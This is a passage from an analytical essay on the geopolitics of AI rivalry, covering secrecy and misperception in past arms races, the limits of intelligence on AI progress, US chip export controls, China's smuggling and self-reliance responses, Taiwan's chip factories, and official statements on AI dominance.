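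Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction without any country having to let inspectors in. Limits on aircraft would have needed close supervision, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Such supervision had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept it at home. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. States hide weakness as well as strength, so an AI leader might refuse inspections because its lead was smaller than it claimed.

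### Why governments keep each other guessing

Fearon's bargaining model starts with states that know things their opponents do not. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask where this uncertainty comes from. In their models, neither side has a secret at first. Each decides how much to invest in its forces, and then they bargain. Across a large class of these models, states have reasons to hide their exact strength even though this creates a risk of war. One likely reason is that an opponent who knows a state's strength can offer it the least it would accept, while an uncertain opponent may offer more to be safe. Meirowitz and Sartori think the incentive to hide strength explains why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. By this reasoning, secrecy around an AI project is weak evidence of aggression, because a state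 with no plans to attack would also want secrecy.

Some weapons lose their value once an enemy knows about them. Green and Long (2017) call these clandestine capabilities in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A cyberattack, for example, may depend on a flaw that the enemy could repair. Hiding such a weapon protects it but prevents it from deterring anyone. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can counter it.

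In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States chose to publish intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. The interception method was useful but not unique, and Soviet air defence was likely to resist expensive changes to its communications. By contrast, the United States allegedly said nothing in the early 1980s about CANOPY WING, a programme to disrupt the Soviet command system, which the Soviets could probably have protected fairly easily. A breakthrough in AI training methods would be more like CANOPY WING, because it would be valuable only while nobody else had it, and rivals could copy it once they knew how it worked. We should therefore expect a leader to hide it.

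A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long's work. The United States apparently managed it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it fed Soviet intelligence misleading technical details. The Soviets learned that the threat was real, but as late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence that they had a system to counter it. An AI leader could similarly demonstrate a model's abilities without revealing its weights or training methods. This might deter a rival from attacking, but it might also show the rival that a breakthrough was possible and worth pursuing.

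Secrecy can also confuse the government that practises it. American "special access programs" restrict knowledge of a project to a short list of people, and very few officials know about every such program. If a government ran its most advanced AI project this way, its diplomats might have to calm a rival without knowing what had alarmed it.

### A secret that gave itself away

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. American scientists did not respond. Igor Golovin, who supported the work of the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov, later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes his remark.

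While serving in the Red Army in 1942, Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to the website Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and when he got no reply he wrote to Stalin. Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

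Flyorov was right, but his inference was only one of several warnings, and the Soviet government was slow to act on any of them. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview*, on the same museum's website, that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because his British agents' information seemed too good. Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb in September 1942, after reports of German work. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, reports of the Anglo-American project and pressure from Soviet scientists also contributed to the decision.

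The Soviet project probably had no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945. Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after the bombing of Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. Flyorov could infer from the silence of the journals that a project existed, but not how close it was to success. This inference was not enough to make a country fighting for its survival divert much effort to a bomb. When an AI laboratory stops publishing, rivals get a similar but weaker clue, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

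### Races against programmes that did not exist

Others have drawn the wrong conclusion from similar evidence. The scientists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany decided against a full programme in 1942. The online essay *Are you really in a race?* describes this and several later mistakes, drawing mainly on books by the historian Richard Rhodes and the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg.

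The best-known example of overestimating a rival's secret programme is the "missile gap". In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps even by 1959. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had falsely boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". The fear he encouraged helped the United States justify a much larger missile programme.

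The discovery also undermined Ellsberg's assumption that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest, because they had passed up their one chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. Analysts who cannot see a programme often estimate its size from what they think the other side wants, and then treat the estimate as proof that the other side wants it. They could use similar circular reasoning about Chinese or American AI programmes.

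Correcting the mistake was also risky. In October 1961 an American official announced in a speech that there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and he took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that this may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, though its effect is hard to separate from the many other causes.

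The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that an honest announcement can also fail to reassure a rival. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks, disbanded its programme and, in 1972, signed a treaty banning the weapons. Soviet officials thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. At least partly for this reason, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The suspicion may also have been an excuse for people who wanted the weapons anyway. But the treaty had no inspection system, so an official who believed in American good faith would have struggled to prove it. An AI leader that claimed to have stopped its project would also struggle to prove it.

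These examples come from an essay about mistaken races, so they may make overestimation look more common than it is. Countries also underestimate their rivals. American officials once expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four years.

### How Iraq's secrecy invited an attack

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to end its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had no such weapons by then. It had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared what they would learn about Saddam Hussein's security.

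The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam personally, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his security. They also wanted access to the palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear this, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

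Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. They had some reason to, since Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and had hidden parts of its biological programme from inspectors for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 2002, American analysts expected Iraq to hide its weapons so well that the absence of direct evidence did not surprise them. This was an extreme form of worst-case inference, because even a lack of evidence could not clear Iraq.

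Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and war would have been avoided, if inspections had not threatened the regime. They may be too confident, since the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have found other reasons to continue. Iraq was also far too weak to deter an invasion, unlike China or the United States. But a government hiding only its vulnerabilities looked exactly like one hiding a weapon, and an AI leader guarding its data centres against sabotage would look much the same.

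### A secret that held for years

Secrecy sometimes delays a rival's reaction. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. According to Green and Long, American leaders kept this quiet because they feared that the Soviets would develop countermeasures, such as quieter submarines. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the Soviets did develop countermeasures. The United States then needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

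The tracking of Soviet submarines threatened the Soviet Union's second-strike capability, and losing that capability is what rivals are supposed to fear most from an AI monopoly. Soviet leaders did not know how exposed they were, so they did not panic. Once they found out, they had no reason to attack because they could make the submarines harder to find. A rival that discovered a decisive AI project late might have no comparable way to protect itself.

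The secret also lasted because nothing visible had changed. Soviet captains could not tell that the Americans had become better at listening, whereas physicists could notice missing articles. An AI breakthrough could stay hidden in the same way if it came from a better algorithm running in existing data centres. A project that needed enormous new data centres would be much harder to conceal.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

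Katzke and Futerman argue that the scale of a superintelligence project would reveal its existence. They are probably right, but a rival considering sabotage would also need to know how far the project had progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises this objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on each side noticing when the other is close to dominance.

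Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but neither reliably shows how advanced a rival's AI is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones, which its developers credited partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A rival may therefore miss a breakthrough that involves no new buildings. Rivals may also misread what they do see. For instance, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and sabotage it.

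Several laboratories at different sites may be making progress at once, and a breakthrough may come too quickly for intelligence agencies to confirm it. Better spying would help, but an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the methods behind it, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. The rival might also spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

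False alarms could lead a rival to attack. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the leader is about to make a decisive breakthrough. The rival's intelligence service would raise the alarm in 90 percent of cases where a breakthrough is imminent, but also in 10 percent of cases where it is not. After an alarm, the chance that a breakthrough is imminent is only about 32 percent. In the bargaining example, the rival attacked once that chance exceeded about 26 percent, so it would attack after any alarm, even though about two in three alarms would be false.

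Slightly worse intelligence could prevent these attacks. If the false-alarm rate rose above about 14 percent, the chance of a real breakthrough after an alarm would fall below the threshold and the rival would hold back. It would then ignore genuine warnings too. (The figures are assumptions, and in practice the people raising the alarm may exaggerate, as some KGB officers did during Operation RYAN.)

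Outsiders can learn a good deal by testing models that companies release. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, whereas outside testing before a release now often took only days or weeks. A longer delay leaves more time for safety work but widens the gap between what a laboratory has and what anyone else has seen. A foreign government could not easily tell whether the laboratory was withholding a model because it was dangerous, because it cost too much to run, or because the armed forces wanted it. A laboratory that delayed a release for safety could therefore look more threatening than one that released its models recklessly.

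In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between civilian and military AI, for example by using distinct hardware for military systems. This could make AI weapons easier to monitor, but it would do less to calm fears of a monopoly bid, because a rival would fear the general-purpose model, which also serves civilians.

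### Would a faster race be clearer?

Sarah Kreps compares the uncertain period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She favours a faster and more transparent race to shorten that period. She also hopes AGI itself would make such crises less likely. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine, and if their forecasts agreed, they would be less likely to misread each other. She acknowledges that such systems could reinforce their users' mistakes.

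Brundage accepts that uncertainty is dangerous but expects rapid change to make it worse. The Cold War balance took years of diplomacy and strategic thinking to become fairly stable, while AI could change the situation within weeks or months. A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might then strike on incomplete information. Brundage also argues that competition makes companies careless, citing the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of 2025, each policy said the company might relax its safeguards if competitors did.

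Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could shorten that period by a decade or more. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, a faster race could shorten the period only slightly, and there is much less time to correct mistakes.

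Kreps's argument gives little support to a monopoly bid. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon, and she assumes that they can see published test results, the amount of computing power in use and other signs of progress. An exclusive project would probably hide many of these signs, so its rivals would remain uncertain about its abilities even after it succeeded. Kreps concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind.

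Brundage suggests that the United States and China might each benefit if the other protected its AI well, just as each would rather the other had secure control of its nuclear weapons. Good security would keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. But it would also shut out the spies each government relies on to judge the other's progress, so the two would need an agreed way to show each other what they were doing.

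In the 1980s, arms negotiators found a way to verify compliance without exposing military secrets. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed a sensor at the exit of a missile plant that could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Kreps suggests that governments could monitor AI similarly, by tracking energy use and computing power and auditing hardware. These methods could show that a country was not building a huge new project, but they could easily miss a better algorithm running on the computers it already had.

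## American chip controls and China's response

A better algorithm is easy to hide, but the chips that run it are physical goods that a government can try to stop at the border. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. This is technology denial, whether or not American officials see it as part of a monopoly bid, and it has lasted long enough to show how a real rival responds.

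### Why so few firms make AI chips

AI chips do the huge numbers of simultaneous simple calculations needed to train and run large models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers need years of practice to make few faulty chips. The factory also needs machines that only a few American, Japanese and Dutch firms can build. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China.

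Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools or software. The United States therefore claims the right to control the chips these factories produce, even when the factory is in Taiwan and the buyer is in Malaysia.

### Four years of controls

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for sending China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chip performance, and more countries covered |
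| December 2024 | Controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and on more tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again |
| December 2025 | Sales of the much stronger H200 allowed to approved Chinese buyers |
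| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips in other countries |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the expansion of the controls as progressive, "albeit in fits and starts". At first, the Commerce Department repeatedly tightened the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under them. The AI Diffusion Rule went much further. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), it capped what most countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import between 2025 and 2027 at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each. Industry and American allies protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule.

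President Trump then relaxed the controls on China itself. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion piece that favours tighter controls, reports that the government negotiated a 25 percent share of the revenue from H200 sales. It also reports that officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips, some to companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

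Chinese companies could also use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts this. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's summary is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because officials think chips sent there are too likely to reach people who are not allowed to have them.

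The rule regulates chip shipments rather than rental. A bill that would let the Commerce Department directly license remote access passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not passed the Senate by early December.

### Denying military use or keeping a lead?

In October 2022 the Commerce Department justified its controls by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons, military planning and surveillance. But three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The two aims are hard to separate because the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army. A control strict enough to stop military AI will therefore also stop most advanced civilian AI.

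The Bureau of Industry and Security defends the 2026 rule mainly on military grounds. It mentions weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the rule restricts the training of advanced models whatever their purpose, except for the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency also calls the United States the "global leader" in the field and promises to promote American technology abroad.

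The wording of the chip rule could make matters worse. An executive order requires American officials to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". As written, the chip rule is therefore meant to keep Chinese companies from training superintelligence. Officials mean AI in general, but a Chinese analyst inclined to assume the worst could take the term literally.

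Some supporters of the controls want to exploit a temporary lead. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls argue that the United States has a limited window to use its advantage in computing power before AI systems can build their successors without human help. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. This is close to Aschenbrenner's case for a lead long enough to allow a pause. China, however, is certain to lose chips, while the promised caution depends on American companies and a future American government.

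Other officials have wanted to sell China more chips to keep it dependent. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This policy is milder than a ban, but it gives China a good reason to distrust the chips it can still buy.

### Money, factories and refused imports

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls of 2022. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, came with a goal of meeting 70 percent of the country's demand for chips within ten years. The state's main investment fund for chips raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. A third round in May 2024 raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. The controls probably help to explain why the third round was so large, though they cannot have caused a policy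 that began eight years before them.

China's output of AI chips has grown from a low base. American officials estimated that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the chips Huawei makes would provide in total only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei would fall further behind because Nvidia would increase its own output and improve its chips.

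China has also refused chips that the United States was willing to sell. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted the imports. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, then halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month, Nvidia said it had the approvals and would resume production. But Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, a small fraction of the number Washington had approved.

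The controls seem to have contributed directly to these refusals. Before 2022, Chinese firms could buy better chips from Nvidia and had little reason to buy Huawei's. If the Chinese government had wanted to build up Huawei, it would have had to force them to switch, which would have hurt China's AI industry. The controls did much of that harm anyway, and Chinese firms learned that American supplies could stop without warning. Keeping out the H200 then protected the market that the controls had created.

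### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smuggling is the one response that the controls clearly caused, since buyers don't need to smuggle chips they can buy legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025, three times as many as the year before. By comparison, all the H20s that China legally bought before April 2025 were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

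The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000, then guessed how much smuggling had gone unnoticed, which raised the total to about 530,000. It combined this figure with a separate estimate of about 700,000, based on sales by dealers inside China. Trade records give some support. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other chips to purchases by Chinese universities.

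Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from legal rental. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal at the time. But when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request, it found only about 86,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

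The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an indictment, unsealed on 8 December, that accuses three men of conspiring to divert Nvidia-powered servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation against the company so far. Prosecutors have yet to prove the allegation in court.

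Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power for AI. The controls have therefore denied China much less than the written rules suggest, and strict enforcement now, four years after the first rules, would feel to China like a sudden new loss.

### Rare earths and other materials

China can also withhold materials that other countries need. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors, weapons and chipmaking machines, and it produces nearly all the world's gallium. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers also use, would require licences. On 3 December 2024, one day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports of both to the United States.

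The timing makes a link with the chip controls very likely in these two cases. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs, not the chip controls. In October 2025, ten days after the United States extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced a much wider system that covered foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths. Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, and their governments temporarily suspended the blacklist extension and the wider rare earth system.

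China already had the power to restrict its exports because it had spent decades building up the industry, and the American controls gave it a reason to use that power. The restrictions seem to have worked. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation is one reason the United States may not commit fully to strict controls.

### Did the controls slow China down or spur it on?

The high price of smuggled chips is the best evidence that the controls slowed Chinese AI. Epoch AI reports that these chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that, or risk losing the goods, if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

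Controls on chipmaking tools may have mattered more than controls on chips. The Council on Foreign Relations says American and allied equipment restrictions have kept SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, from getting beyond an older generation of technology. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* agrees that the tool controls make mass production more costly, but it also points to unreliable software for Chinese chips, a problem that would exist without any controls. China was also well behind Taiwan in chipmaking before 2022, so American policy can explain only part of today's gap. The gap in AI models is much smaller, although Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls among the reasons it could grow to as much as nine months.

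China's reluctance to import the H200 is the best evidence that the controls encouraged self-reliance. If China had only wanted to relieve a shortage, it would have taken every chip it could get. Instead, it accepted slower progress now in return for a larger domestic industry later. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would only push China further toward self-reliance. But they have a commercial interest in saying so, and the smuggling figures suggest that Chinese developers are far from ready to do without Nvidia.

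Rhodium Group's scenarios help to show what the two sides disagree about. It compared a looser policy, in which Chinese firms may rent computing power through big American cloud companies, with strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences. These are its estimates of how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

| American policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
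|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the American lead in both columns of the table. But if Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese output grow quickly, and that it would otherwise grow slowly, the choice is between the top left and bottom right cells, where the American lead in 2030 is the same.

Strict controls would still double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. Someone who expects AI to begin improving itself by then will care much more about 2027 than about 2030. But in the strict scenario with fast Chinese growth, the American lead would peak and then shrink by more than half. A leader in that position has its own reasons to hurry, or even to strike, before its rival catches up.

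### What denial does to Taiwan's safety

Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, for reasons that have little to do with chips. Chips could still affect whether and when it uses force, and the effect differs between seizing Taiwan's chip factories, blockading them and destroying them.

China probably could not solve a chip shortage by seizing Taiwan's factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that the company's factories could not operate after an invasion, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. ASML would stop servicing its machines, and many engineers might flee or refuse to work. Two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, suggested in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. But the more completely the United States cuts China off from the chips, the weaker this deterrent becomes, because China has less to lose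 if the factories are destroyed.

The same reasoning makes a blockade or an attack on the factories more attractive. Suppose the leader adds 100 units of computing power a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. A rival that adds 60, with 50 from Taiwan, would cripple its own AI industry by stopping production there. Now suppose that denial leaves the rival with only 10 units, all made at home. If Taiwan's factories stopped, it would lose nothing, and the leader's yearly additions would fall to 10 as well. (The numbers are invented, and chips already in use would keep the leader ahead for some time.)

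Smuggling and rental weaken this effect, because nearly all of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies get by these routes come from Taiwan. As long as China gets almost half of its computing power this way, it has a stake in keeping Taiwan's factories open. The remote-access rule would reduce that stake if it succeeded.

There are strong reasons not to overstate this. Chinese manufacturers still buy large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan for phones, cars and machinery, so a blockade would hurt them badly even if they received no AI chips. A war could also bring in the United States. China has already been through one severe cutoff without attacking. In September 2020, American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, where it had been one of the largest customers. Huawei's phone business collapsed, and China responded by investing at home.

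TSMC is now building factories in Arizona. These would leave the United States less exposed to a blockade of Taiwan, making a blockade less useful to China. But they could also weaken the American interest in defending the island. Whether the factories make Taiwan safer depends on which effect matters more to Beijing.

### How close is this to 1941?

The oil embargo was so dangerous because Japan could not do without oil, would soon run out, hoped to seize more by force and rejected the American terms.

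AI chips are not yet as vital to China as oil was to Japan in 1941. Japan's fleet could not sail without oil, but China's economy and armed forces would carry on much as before without new Nvidia chips, and its developers could use Huawei's chips at a higher cost. The chips would become vital only if advanced AI turned out to determine which countries are powerful, or if Chinese leaders came to believe that it would. American officials and companies who describe AI in these terms encourage that belief, which makes China's situation more like Japan's.

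The timing also differs. Japan burned its oil and could work out roughly when it would run out, but chips keep working for years, so China's computing power would still grow under strict controls, only more slowly than America's. This resembles the other pressure on Japan in 1941, the expected decline of its fleet relative to the American one. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, Chinese computing power falls from a sixth of the American level to a twelfth in 2027. That decline is steep, but it sets no date after which fighting becomes impossible. A belief that self-improving AI was about to arrive could create such a deadline.

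China has much less to gain from force than Japan seemed to have. The Dutch oil fields were poorly defended, and engineers can repair a damaged well. China could not capture a working chip industry by invasion, because the tools, materials and expertise come from half a dozen countries. It could destroy its rival's chip supply, which might be enough if it only wanted to stop a monopoly bid, but it could not replace its own supply that way. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths and offering to resume exports in return for concessions, whereas Japan had no export that the United States could not do without. China's nuclear weapons also protect it and give it another reason to avoid war.

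The terms are harder to compare. In November 1941 the United States asked Japan to leave China and Indochina. It has attached no such demand to its chip controls, so China does not have to choose between its supplies and a humiliating retreat, but it also can do nothing to get the controls lifted for good. In practice Washington has been willing to trade, allowing H200 sales for a share of the revenue and suspending restrictions in return for rare earths. Roosevelt never held the meeting that Konoye proposed in 1941, whereas Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen only days after the remote-access rule came out.

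Roosevelt's 1941 freeze became a total oil embargo because officials refused every licence. The 2026 rule carries a similar risk because it also works through licences, which officials will consider case by case. If they refused every application, they could cut off China's rented computing power without any new decision by the president, and Beijing would have no way of knowing whether he had intended it.

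## How governments and firms have answered bids for AI dominance

Beijing has to interpret American statements as well as export controls. Since 2025, American officials and company heads have said openly that the United States should dominate AI, and other governments and firms have had time to respond. China has competed hard, and Chinese companies have copied American models, but there is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged or attacked an AI project to prevent a monopoly.

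### American claims and Chinese replies

In January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump signed an executive order that made it official policy to enhance America's "global AI dominance". *Winning the Race*, his July 2025 action plan, calls for technological dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged". A rival could easily read that as a monopoly bid, but the plan also encourages American companies to publish open models and sell AI systems to allies, which an exclusive project would not do. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compares it to the Manhattan Project. The mission pools the data and computers of government laboratories for scientific research, which is far less than the crash programme for AGI that the USCC had recommended.

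On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he also thought a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China. Yet he accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

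The next day, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

Trump and Amodei disagree about how fast to develop AI, but China would remain behind under either approach. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues that democracies must lead in developing AI. If China agreed to a slowdown on these terms, it would help preserve its disadvantage, and it would want to know what it would get in return.

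China's official replies have been critical but restrained. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest and that all countries should develop AI together. In July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, but neither he nor Guo threatened to stop an American project.

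Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, went further, telling a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports the remark under a headline that presents it as China's warning to the United States, although Gao was not speaking for the government. Even he did not mention force. He expected open-source models to undermine American dominance and China's control of rare earths to limit American military use of AI.

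Xin Qiang, a Fudan University academic whom Chen quotes, argues that AI governance should not become a way to lock in an existing lead. This is closer to the official position. However, Chen was writing for the state-run Global Times, which is unlikely to quote a Chinese expert who thinks American dominance would be tolerable or who wants to sabotage it.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

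Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe the story, but technology companies also have a commercial interest in policies that treat AI as a race.

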